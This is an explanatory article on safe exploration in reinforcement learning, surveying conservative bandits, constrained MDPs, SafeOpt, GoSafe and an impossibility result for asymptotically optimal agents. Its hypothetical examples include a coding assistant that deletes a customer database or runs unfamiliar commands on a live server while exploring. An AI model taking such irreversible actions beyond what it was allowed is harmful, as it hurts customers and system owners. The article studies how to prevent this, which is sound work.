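# Limits on exploration when AI models learn from live users and real environments

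## Why learning by trial costs more outside a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It then adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy, and in current AI systems it is usually a large neural network such as a language model.

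Learning by trial became well known through board games and video games, where a program can lose a million matches and waste only electricity. Companies now apply it to agents that write software and operate websites, and engineers use it on robots. In these settings, a failed trial can cost somebody money or break something, which limits how much a model can keep learning by trial outside a simulator.

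Suppose a coding assistant keeps encountering the same kind of bug. Its usual fix works 70 percent of the time. It has never tried a second fix, which it estimates has a 30 percent chance of working 90 percent of the time and a 70 percent chance of working only 40 percent of the time. The second fix's expected success rate is therefore 55 percent, so an assistant that always picks the option with the higher expected rate will never try it. Exploration means trying it anyway, partly to learn from the result.

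Twenty tries would almost always be enough to tell a fix that works 90 percent of the time from one that works 40 percent of the time. On average, they would lead to three extra failed repairs. If a thousand bugs of this kind are on the way, the expected gain is nearly sixty extra successful repairs, so the experiment seems worthwhile.

Researchers evaluate such choices by their regret, the reward lost over time compared with always taking the best action. If the best action earns r\* on average and the action at step t earns r(t) on average, regret after T steps is the sum of r\* − r(t) over all T steps. If the untried fix works 40 percent of the time, the twenty tries add 20 × 0.3 = 6 failed repairs to the regret. If it works 90 percent of the time, an assistant that never tries it loses 0.2 repairs per bug, or 200 over the thousand bugs. This regret from caution is harder to notice because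 the repairs that would have worked are never recorded.

A model can learn on-policy, from data its current version produced, or off-policy, from data that an earlier version or a different system produced. Off-policy learning needs no new trials, but the old records here contain thousands of familiar fixes and none of the new one. The assistant can learn little about the new fix from them, so someone has to run it somewhere.

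### The same bug in a container and in a shop

Where the assistant tries out a repair matters a great deal. A developer can put a faulty program and its tests into a container, an isolated copy of a software system. A thousand copies of the assistant can each attempt a repair and run the tests in an identical container, and the developer then throws the containers away. Starting again from a fresh container is called a reset, because it returns the environment to its starting state for another trial. Resets also make the results easier to interpret, since every attempt starts from the same state and a consistent difference in outcome therefore comes from what the assistant did.

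Developers do this on a large scale. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes more than 10,000 such environments, which the model's developers built from real bug reports and code changes from thousands of software projects in nine programming languages.

If the bug is in the live checkout system of an online shop instead, there is only one checkout, customers are using it, and the shop can't undo a shipment. To compare two versions of a live product, a company usually runs an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random and compares the results. No customer can make the same purchase twice from the same starting point, so random assignment partly replaces the resets used in the container by creating two groups that are alike on average. However, one group gets the worse version until the test ends.

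A trial outside the container can do four kinds of harm, and regret, as defined above, measures only the first, which is lost reward. The assistant could have given the customer a fix that works 70 percent of the time, but it tried a worse one. In a container the assistant loses reward in the same way, but nobody is waiting for the repair.

Learning by trial can also harm people whose interests the reward leaves out. A coding assistant's score may depend only on whether the tests pass, even if its patch slows down a payment service that three other teams rely on. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) argues against training web agents on real sites partly because their actions may interfere with other users or break the sites' rules. It also notes that many sites block automated visitors.

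Wear and resets add expense and delay even when nothing goes wrong. A robot's joints wear out, and after each failed grasp someone or something has to put the object back. The robot also can't practise faster than real time. Similarly, an engineer who wants to repeat a trial on a production database must first restore it.

Averages are least useful for judging irreversible harm. The comparison of three failed repairs with sixty successes is valid only if all failures are about equally bad and the assistant can carry on afterwards. Neither condition holds if the assistant deletes even one customer database that has no backup, or if a robot falls down the stairs or onto a person.

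### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the field's best-known early statement of this problem, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" among five research problems concerning accidents. Their example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. They observed that a bad move in an Atari game can at worst lose some points, while one in the real world may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it can't get out of.

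Standard exploration methods do not try to avoid dangerous actions. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max assumes that untried actions will be highly rewarding. Given enough time, a cleaning robot using either method would try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) suggests that more sophisticated exploration could be more dangerous, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more harm than one that occasionally acts at random. The paper also suggests that much of the danger can be avoided with very little prior knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know only a little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

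Engineers usually dealt with the danger by hard-coding a response to it. For example, a learning helicopter might climb automatically whenever it came too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for a power grid. The paper's other suggestions included practising in simulation, exploring freely only where even the worst action is recoverable, and checking risky actions with a human. Human checks are hard to scale because an agent may need far more trials than any person can review.

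Amodei and colleagues set out a research agenda and reported no new experiments. They didn't claim to have discovered the problem of safe exploration, which they called arguably the most studied of their five problems. They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. People now disagree about that judgement.

### Why the disagreement matters now

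Language models have since moved from answering questions to operating software, but most do not learn from the results. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) before release and then freeze them. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning users could make it forget its earlier training.

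An agent can still explore when its weights are frozen. An agent that runs an unfamiliar command on a live server to see what happens is exploring, even if it remembers what it learned only until the session ends.

Lifting the freeze also has financial backing. Some coding assistants already train on their users' behaviour, and Noeri, a company founded by two Stanford professors, has announced $110 million in funding for AI that improves through its work inside a business. Noeri promises that a person will review each change for approval, which applies the human check of 2016 to changes in the system instead of single actions.

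David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make the fullest argument for learning this way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They start by claiming that human writing is running out as a source of improvement. Most of the data that could make a strong model stronger has already been used in training or soon will be, and that data doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Human ratings are limited in a similar way. If an expert scores an action without seeing its results, the agent can't find strategies that the expert undervalues.

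Their remedy is to use a signal that comes from the consequences of the action, which they call grounded reward. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can still supply the signal if they report what happened to them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. In the running example, the assistant would learn from whether customers' payments went through over the following month, which a reviewer looking at the patch can only guess.

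Silver and Sutton make a good case that trials can yield knowledge which human data lacks. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They also cite AlphaZero, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. But a proof checker is a nearly perfect contained environment, because it resets instantly, gives a definite verdict and has no customers to harm. The same is true of chess and Go. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents of the simulator era never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They say much less about the harm and expense that trials could bring in a hospital or a business, mainly that they expect practical methods of real-world exploration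 to come.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that learning from physical experience is limited by the time it takes, and counts this limit as a safety benefit. A new drug, for example, needs trials that no one can finish overnight, however good the AI that designed it. This delay may act as a "natural brake" on AI systems improving themselves.

### Checking a result and repeating a trial

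Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, asked in June 2026 why AI had improved so much faster at some tasks than at others. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he started with computer use, meaning agents that click through websites and applications as a person would. The results are easy to verify, since either the right item got ordered or it didn't, but he wrote that progress had been much slower than in coding or mathematics.

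Patel's explanation is that a domain must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a replayable copy of the environment. Code meets this condition, but Amazon's checkout doesn't, because Amazon will detect and block a thousand bots going through the same purchase. Replay matters so much because models currently learn so little from each attempt in training. By his rough estimate, they need about a million times as much experience as people to learn the same thing.

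For websites, the obstacle may be temporary. Patel himself thought so, though he said building copies of common applications was very labour-intensive for now. Work by Chae and colleagues in March had already suggested that it could take less labour. They gave a coding agent screenshots of real websites and had it rebuild each site with a working database, a reset script and programs that check whether a task succeeded. They made 149 clones, which took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost an average of $3.60 each. They then trained two small language models on successful attempts in 97 clones and tested them on sites outside the training set, where success rates rose by 6 and 9 percentage points.

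However, the gains started from a low base. One of the two models went from 7.9 to 13.9 percent, so it still failed most of the time. Four graduate students inspected a sample of the clones and found that about 90 percent of the functions worked, but the automatic checks judged success correctly in only 76 percent of cases. Some of what a model learns in a cheap copy does carry over, but the copy reproduces only the shop's pages and database, not its other customers.

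Patel's harder cases are tasks that seem impossible to simulate, such as building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. By the second attempt, the world will also have changed. Reinforcement learning researchers call such environments reset-free and non-stationary, and Patel says the difficulty is old.

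I would put more weight on this part of the argument than on the part about computer use.

 

An election clearly happens only once, but the evidence on computer use is limited to a single comparison without benchmark figures. Patel also names other possible explanations for the result, such as the shortage of good visual training data.

### The bet that simulated practice will generalise

Patel also describes a position he doubts, which he takes to be the main research bet of the AI companies. On this view, a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general habits of problem-solving: making a plan, noticing an error, recovering, and keeping at an ambiguous task for weeks. Poor sample efficiency in training would then matter little, because the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model could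 learn the particulars of a workplace during the session by holding months of documents and conversation in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, so nobody would need to update its weights from live use. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert making a similar prediction, that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning on the job.

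This bet has considerable support. Models now handle longer and more ambitious coding tasks, as Patel grants, and the web agents in the cloning experiment improved on sites they had never seen. Patel's main evidence against the bet is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel reads this as a sign that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He calls the matter an open empirical question, which seems right.

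A more practical worry is that environments remain expensive to build and don't change once built, according to *AutoGym* (2026), which proposes a way to generate them automatically. A model could instead predict the environment's responses, as in *EnvACE* (2026), where a language model practices by predicting what its tools would return. But those predictions may be wrong, and the paper advises still using real execution and verification wherever the consequences are serious.

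Silver and Sutton have taken different directions since their joint paper. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion to develop agents that learn in simulated environments, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They call this the big world hypothesis.

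Both bets could be partly right, because general skill and local knowledge differ. A model that has practised in ten thousand containers may need two attempts at a repair where a less experienced one needs twenty. But suppose the shop's payment provider sometimes charges a card twice after a timeout. A container will include that behaviour only if somebody already knew about it and built it in. The assistant can check the documentation or ask an engineer, but if neither source has the answer, it can only find out by trial on the live system.

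## Mathematical results on exploring while guaranteeing a minimum return

The owner of a live checkout might let an assistant try unfamiliar repairs as long as their total cost is limited. Researchers have studied this condition mathematically, asking how quickly a learner can improve if its total reward must never fall far below what the old method would have earned.

The simplest version uses a model called the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and receives a noisy reward, but never finds out what reward the other actions would have given. For the coding assistant, a round is one bug and the actions are the available fixes.

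Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a guarantee to this model. They imagined a company that wants to test new content for its website but needs cash to operate, so its total revenue can never be more than 10 percent below what it would usually have earned by that point. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default action and α the fraction that the company can afford to lose, here 0.1. After every round t, the average rewards of the actions chosen so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t.

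### How Conservative UCB decides when to explore

The exploration budget is the amount by which the learner's total exceeds this floor. Playing the default adds αμ₀ to it, and playing an action that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it. The learner doesn't know the averages of the other actions, so it can't compute the budget exactly. It uses confidence intervals, which are ranges that all contain the true averages with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. In each round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), goes through four steps:

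1. It computes an interval for each action from the trials so far.
2. It proposes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. This choice is optimistic, because an action with few trials has a wide interval.
3. It works out the budget that would remain after the proposed action, counting every trial of a non-default action, past or proposed, at the lower end of its interval.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the default.

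Suppose the default earns 0.5 on average and α = 0.1. The floor rises by 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An action that nobody has tried might earn nothing, so its first trial could reduce the budget by 0.45, and nine default rounds must come first. With α = 0.01, each default round adds only 0.005 and a first trial could reduce the budget by 0.495, so 99 default rounds are needed. The number of default rounds needed is (1 − α)/α, whatever the default earns. With α = 0.1, the coding assistant whose usual fix works 70 percent of the time would therefore also need nine ordinary repairs before trying a new fix.

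One trial gives little information about a noisy action, so the lower end of the action's interval can stay at zero for a long time. With four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000, the tighter of the paper's two interval formulas requires about 50 trials before the lower end rises above zero for an action that earns 0.6 on average. Until then, the algorithm subtracts 0.45 from the budget for each trial, although the action is better than the default. It later adds much of this amount back, because it re-estimates the reward from all past trials whenever the intervals narrow.

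### The price of the guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB never breaks the floor and its regret after n rounds is

O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)).

Here K is the number of actions other than the default, and O means "at most a constant multiple of". L sets the width of the confidence intervals. It grows at most logarithmically with n and also depends on K and δ. The first term is the regret of UCB without a floor, and the second is the regret that the floor adds.

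The two terms are added because the learner eventually finishes exploring. UCB stops proposing an action that falls short of the best one by Δ after at most about 4L/Δ² trials. Bad actions can therefore reduce the budget by only a limited amount, which a limited number of default rounds can restore. Once the learner has settled on an action that beats the default, each further round adds to the budget and the floor no longer limits its choices.

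A more obvious method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play only the default until the budget could cover everything that UCB might lose over the whole period, and then run UCB freely. Its guaranteed regret is larger than UCB's by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the worked example. BudgetFirst has to build up enough budget for the worst case before it explores, whereas Conservative UCB can begin exploring after nine rounds and return to the default if it needs more budget.

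No algorithm that meets the floor can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case. Wu and colleagues proved that every such algorithm has, for some set of rewards, a regret of at least a constant times the larger of √(Kn) and K/(αμ₀). This lower bound matches their upper bound up to the factor L.

The second part of the lower bound comes from improvements too small to test. Suppose each of the K alternatives is either slightly better or slightly worse than the default, by an amount Δ. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials per alternative, and if they are all worse, the trials lose about K/Δ of reward in total. For a small enough Δ, this is more than the αμ₀n that the learner can lose over n rounds without breaching the floor. The learner then can't test all the alternatives properly, and if one of them is better, the learner misses a gain of Δ in most rounds. These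 missed gains add up to about K/(αμ₀).

The paper's simulations had a default action that earned 0.5, one better action that earned 0.6 and three worse ones that earned 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB rose as α approached zero. When α was fixed at 0.1 and the simulations ran longer, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unconstrained UCB. Another method, Unbalanced MOSS, had very low regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds because it was designed to meet it only at the end.

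An additive loss term can still be large. For these rewards, with α = 0.1, the term in the detailed version of the theorem comes to about 5,400 units of reward over 10,000 rounds, while playing the default every time would lose only 1,000. The theorem shows how the term scales, but over 10,000 rounds it doesn't guarantee that exploring beats always playing the default. More traffic makes the term smaller per round, if the conditions of the theorem continue to hold.

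### A floor under every single step

Under a cumulative floor, good results for nine customers can offset a failed experiment on a tenth. This may be acceptable for clicks on a website, but *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) was motivated by clinical trials, where good results for earlier patients don't justify giving the next one a bad treatment. It requires the expected reward to stay above a threshold at every step, with high probability.

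Under this rule, reward earned earlier does not allow the learner to take more risk later. In the worked example, the learner could play the default a million times and still not be allowed to choose an action that might earn nothing. Khezeli and Bitar make exploration possible by assuming that actions are mixtures, such as combinations of treatments, and that the reward is linear in the ingredients. The learner can then make a small change to a safe mixture and learn from the result. In their simulation, the default earned 2.24 and the threshold was 80 percent of that, so the exploratory ingredient could make up 22.4 percent of the mixture. Over 250 runs, their algorithm never went below the threshold, while one designed for a cumulative floor did so early on. The stricter algorithm had higher regret at first, but its regret grew more slowly as it learned which other mixtures were safe.

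A software repair is harder to apply at partial strength than a treatment, but a learner can randomise between actions. If it plays the untried action with probability 0.1 and the default otherwise, its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which just meets the floor. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses mixtures of this kind in tasks with several steps. The floor applies to each complete attempt, and the loss from caution is still additive.

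Randomising produces one trial every ten rounds on average, the same rate as playing nine default rounds before each first trial. I think this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the expected result before the draw.

 A customer for whom the draw selects a bad repair still gets a bad repair.

### When actions have delayed consequences

Unlike an action in a bandit, a repair on a live system can change the conditions for the next one. For example, if the assistant tries a patch that reorganises the shop's database, its usual fix may work less well from then on.

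Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this makes a minimum return harder to guarantee. Falling back on the default policy may not rebuild the budget, because the learner may be in a state the default would never have reached. The learner must therefore predict which states an exploratory policy could lead to before running it.

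The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data so far. It finds the policy that does best under the most favourable of these models. It then estimates the value of that policy and the earlier exploratory ones under the least favourable model. If the total stays above the floor, it runs the new policy for a limited time. Otherwise, it runs the default policy.

Total regret still grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, as it does without a guaranteed minimum return. But the proof only limits the number of default steps to that same rate, whereas in the bandit setting that number is nearly constant. If the environment resets after each attempt, the number of cautious attempts grows only logarithmically.

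Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom in which a manager orders goods each month without knowing the demand. The default ordering rule earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best possible rule earned 0.603. CUCRL2 always met the minimum return, while the unconstrained version often fell below it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. The proof also assumes that the system can get from any state to any other under every policy, so it does not cover settings where irreversible harm is possible.

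### Where live products break the assumptions

All these guarantees require a loss the learner can measure. A bandit learner receives each reward before its next choice, but a shop may need a month to find out whether a repair harmed its payments. Harm to people whose interests aren't included in the reward doesn't reduce the budget.

Users of language models often say only which of two answers they prefer. This can show that one answer is better, but not whether both are good, so a requirement to earn at least ninety percent of the default's reward has no clear meaning. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) proved that a safety test designed for numerical rewards can fail with this kind of feedback. The learner may never become certain enough to explore, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It also learns nothing when it falls back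 on the default by showing the default answer twice.

Deb and colleagues instead score an answer by its probability of beating the best one available, and they pair the default with an answer the learner is uncertain about. In simulations with α = 0.05, an unconstrained learner's cumulative score fell to 83.9 percent of the default's and stayed below the floor for about 100 rounds. The cautious learner's score never fell below 99.1 percent, but its regret was 1.39 times as high. The floor applies only to the better of the two answers, so a user can still see a bad one. The researchers also tuned the algorithms beyond what their proofs cover, so the safety in these tests is an empirical result.

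A second assumption is that each action's average reward stays the same, because the confidence intervals combine old trials with new ones. Suppose the default used to earn 0.5 and now earns 0.6 because customers have changed. A learner that still uses the old figure keeps its floor at 0.45, so it can fall 25 percent below the current default without registering a violation. If the default has instead dropped to 0.4, each fallback round earns 0.05 less than the old floor, but the learner still counts it as 0.5 and records a gain of 0.05.

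Wu and colleagues also studied rewards that an adversary can change at will, which covers any kind of drift in the alternatives. The extra regret from the guarantee then rises from order 1/(αμ₀) to order 1/(αμ₀)², or from 20 to 400 in the worked example, before other factors. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase, and they still required the default's reward to stay fixed. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) leaves a changing default to future work, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still assumes fixed reward parameters and a known default reward.

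Not knowing the default's average is a smaller problem if the average is stable. The learner can estimate it as it learns, which changes the bound of Wu and colleagues only by a constant factor. A company with years of records may already have a good estimate. But as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out, data from the default may provide little information about actions that differ from it.

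In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) measured this effect using a small simulation with 20 past observations and 200 new rounds. When all the past observations came from the default, a cautious learner that never revised its early safety estimates fell back on the default in 91.8 percent of rounds. With varied past observations, it did so in 19.4 percent. Revaluing old decisions as new data came in, much as Conservative UCB does, reduced the 91.8 percent to 12.1 percent. The simulation used stable, linear rewards, and Cheng makes no claim about drifting rewards or live retail traffic.

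Finally, the worked example depends on a trial never earning less than zero. Under that assumption, deleting a customer database would reduce the budget by 0.45, the same amount as a failed repair.

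## Safe sets, irreversible mistakes and what cautious learners never find

To rule out harm such as a deleted customer database, researchers need a limit that is separate from the reward.

### A price on harm

The usual way of writing such a limit starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which each action can change the conditions for the next. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, and a limit d on it. The cost could be 1 whenever the assistant causes an outage and 0 otherwise. If R(π) is the average reward per repair under policy π, and C(π) is the average cost, the learner must

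maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Many methods solve this by turning the limit into a price. They work with a combined score called the Lagrangian,

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which goes up while the cost exceeds d and down while it is below d.

Suppose a quick repair earns a reward of 1 but causes an outage one time in ten, while a careful repair earns 0.7 and never causes one. The shop will accept one outage per hundred repairs, so d = 0.01. With a penalty of λ per outage, the quick repair is worth 1 − 0.1λ on average, and the assistant prefers it until λ passes 3. If λ starts at zero and rises after each repair by a tenth of the expected outage rate's excess over d, each quick repair raises it by 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.009. The assistant therefore makes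 about 333 quick repairs before it first switches to careful ones, causing about 33 outages, ten times as many as the limit allows. After that, λ hovers around 3, the assistant uses the quick repair about one time in ten, and the average outage rate settles at the limit of 0.01.

Training broke the limit before it produced a policy that keeps to it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that this is typical of methods for constrained Markov decision processes. A high initial penalty for outages would prevent some of the outages in the example, but only if the assistant already knew that quick repairs cause them. Without other information, it can only estimate how many outages quick repairs cause by making quick repairs and counting the outages.

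Mistakes don't matter much when the learner runs in a container that can be restarted. Many standard methods assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) consider this assumption reasonable where the learner can always restart, but unreasonable where it must never enter certain states.

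A limit on average harm also permits some harm indefinitely. For example, a limit of one outage per hundred repairs allows outages to continue at that rate, however severe each one is. A stricter rule requires the system to avoid unsafe states at every step, including during training. To follow it, the system needs a way to establish that an action is safe before trying it.

### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

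*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an influential algorithm designed for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries, where a bad choice can be painful. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest score, and every setting it tries must score at least h, the safety threshold.

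It needs two pieces of prior knowledge. Someone must supply at least one setting that is known to be safe, called the seed. Someone must also know how fast the score can change from one setting to the next, which gives a maximum slope L. SafeOpt then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores, to compute a confidence interval for the score of each setting. A new setting x′ enters the safe set if some setting x that is already in it satisfies

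l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where l(x) is the lower end of the interval for x and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings.

Suppose the coding assistant is tuning how long the shop's checkout waits for the payment provider before trying again. The current wait is 1 second, and the lower end of the interval for its score is 0.6 above the threshold. If the score can change by at most 2 per second of waiting time, the wait must change by at least 0.6/2 = 0.3 seconds before the score can fall to the threshold. All waits from 0.7 to 1.3 seconds are therefore safe to try. If the assistant tries 1.3 seconds and finds a score at least 0.8 above the threshold, it can certify another 0.4 seconds, up to 1.7.

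SafeOpt has to divide its trials between improving the score and enlarging the safe set. Within the safe set, it keeps one list of settings that could still be the best and another of settings near the edge that would let it certify a new setting as safe if they scored as high as their intervals allow. It tries whichever setting on either list has the widest interval, and repeats until every interval on both lists is narrow enough.

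Trials at the edge of the safe set are necessary even though they often score badly. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler learner that always picked the most promising setting in its safe set, using 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each. The simpler learner sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge, so its safe set stopped growing. SafeOpt had lower regret on average.

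### The better setting beyond the gap

Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes as close as the user likes to the best setting it can reach safely. That setting may be much worse than the best safe setting overall.

Suppose the provider makes its own second attempt after about 2 seconds. If the checkout retries at nearly the same moment, some customers pay twice, so waits between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds are unsafe. The score peaks at 0.8 above the threshold for a wait of 1.3 seconds, falls steadily to the threshold at 1.8 seconds, and rises again after 2.2 seconds until it reaches 1.4 at a wait of 3 seconds.

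Even with perfect measurements, SafeOpt never reaches 3 seconds. From 1.3 seconds it can certify waits up to 1.7. The score at 1.7 is only 0.16 above the threshold, so the next step is just 0.08 seconds, to 1.78, and the one after that is 0.016. The steps shrink as the margin does, and the safe set never extends past 1.8 seconds. More patience would not help, because a certificate covers every wait within a certain distance. Any certificate that reached past 2.2 seconds would also cover 2 seconds, which is unsafe. With only one number to tune, the assistant has no safe way around the unsafe waits, though it might find one if it were tuning two at once.

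The usual way of measuring regret does not count this loss. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues measured regret against the best setting that could be reached safely. An unconstrained learner had negative regret by this measure because it was free to find better settings that SafeOpt could not reach, but it also tried a number of unsafe ones.

They ran two further tests on recorded data. One used users' film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user, all the learners began from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt went on to choose *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The unconstrained learner chose more varied films, and its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. The other test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. In both tests the unconstrained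 learner soon made an unsafe choice, while SafeOpt rarely made one and explored a large part of the reachable set. The learners could choose only options with recorded results, so the tests put no viewers or rats at risk.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed maximum slope. If the checkout's score can actually change by 3 per second, a margin of 0.6 covers a change in the wait of only 0.2 seconds, and some of the waits that SafeOpt certified may be unsafe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) criticises most methods of this kind for making safety depend on an additional critical parameter. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that can certify a setting from its own confidence interval without using the slope, but its safety then depends entirely on the statistical model being right.

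A maximum slope makes sense for a waiting time or a motor's voltage, but it is much harder to define for software repairs. Two database commands can differ by a single condition, yet one corrects a customer's address while the other overwrites every address in the table. A useful measure of distance would have to place these commands far apart, which would require already knowing what they do.

The gap remains after ten years of further work. The 2025 method of Prajapat and colleagues learns how a moving system responds to its controls, which is a harder problem than tuning a number. Their proof compares the method only with policies that are connected to the known ones by a continuous path of safe policies. They write that a learner which executes only safe policies cannot discover the others.

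### Crossing the gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt checks whether a setting was safe only after the trial, but there are usually signs before a robot fails. A pole tilts before a badly tuned controller drops it, and switching to a better controller might still save it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this warning time to try settings that SafeOpt would have ruled out.

The method first runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position. It then tries the certified controllers from other positions to learn which controllers can recover from which positions. After that, it tries controllers outside the safe set. If the robot approaches the edge of the region where it is known to be able to recover, a backup controller takes over and the learner records the trial as stopped. Otherwise, the new controller joins the safe set and SafeOpt can explore the settings around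 it.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging the arm underneath it. GoSafe tuned two of the numbers that determine how the motor reacts. It used 20 trials for ordinary SafeOpt and 100 to learn where it could recover, then searched more widely. The backup controller stopped most of the wider trials early, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole procedure.

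A less cautious method, which avoided settings that looked likely to fail but did not forbid them, found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another. It dropped the pole 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second. GoSafe avoided every failure but needed more than 120 trials. The comparison is only rough, because Baumann and colleagues gave the less cautious method a setting that favoured faster exploration. SafeOpt's caution sacrificed little performance on this pendulum, because the controller beyond the gap was only slightly better.

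To guarantee finding the best controller overall, GoSafe needs a seed, a maximum slope and measurements of the robot's state that are frequent enough to let it intervene in time. The best controller must also keep the robot within the region from which a backup can recover. If that controller would swing the pole to an angle outside this region on the way to a good result, GoSafe stops the trial and never observes the result.

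Companies can do something similar with software by releasing a change to live traffic and restoring the old version if errors increase. In the checkout example, the assistant could try a 3-second wait directly while somebody watches the number of failed payments. This works when harm builds up slowly and restoring the old version can stop it, but it doesn't help with a command that deletes a database in less than a second.

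### Learners that have to try everything

Both algorithms need someone to know something about the dangers in advance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if a learner has no such knowledge but is guaranteed to find the best way to behave eventually, it will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous environment, however carefully it explores.

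An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that is still possible from its current position. This is a weak requirement because past mistakes don't count against the agent. If it falls into a trap where every action earns nothing, it is behaving optimally from then on.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way of earning nearly the maximum reward for ever. Under these assumptions, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, it is true with probability 1 that either the event happens or the agent eventually has no further recognisable opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. For example, a robot that can no longer reach the stairs can't fall down them or clean the upper floor.

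To see how the proof works, suppose the agent has pulled a lever n times and received a shock every time. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it pull number n + 1 produces the maximum reward for ever. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it can't permanently stop pulling the lever. The same argument applies after every later pull, so an agent that keeps getting the opportunity pulls the lever infinitely often. It does the same with every other course of action that a computer program could specify. If one of them has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving is at most 37 percent after 100 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000.

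One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to test whether it could fly.

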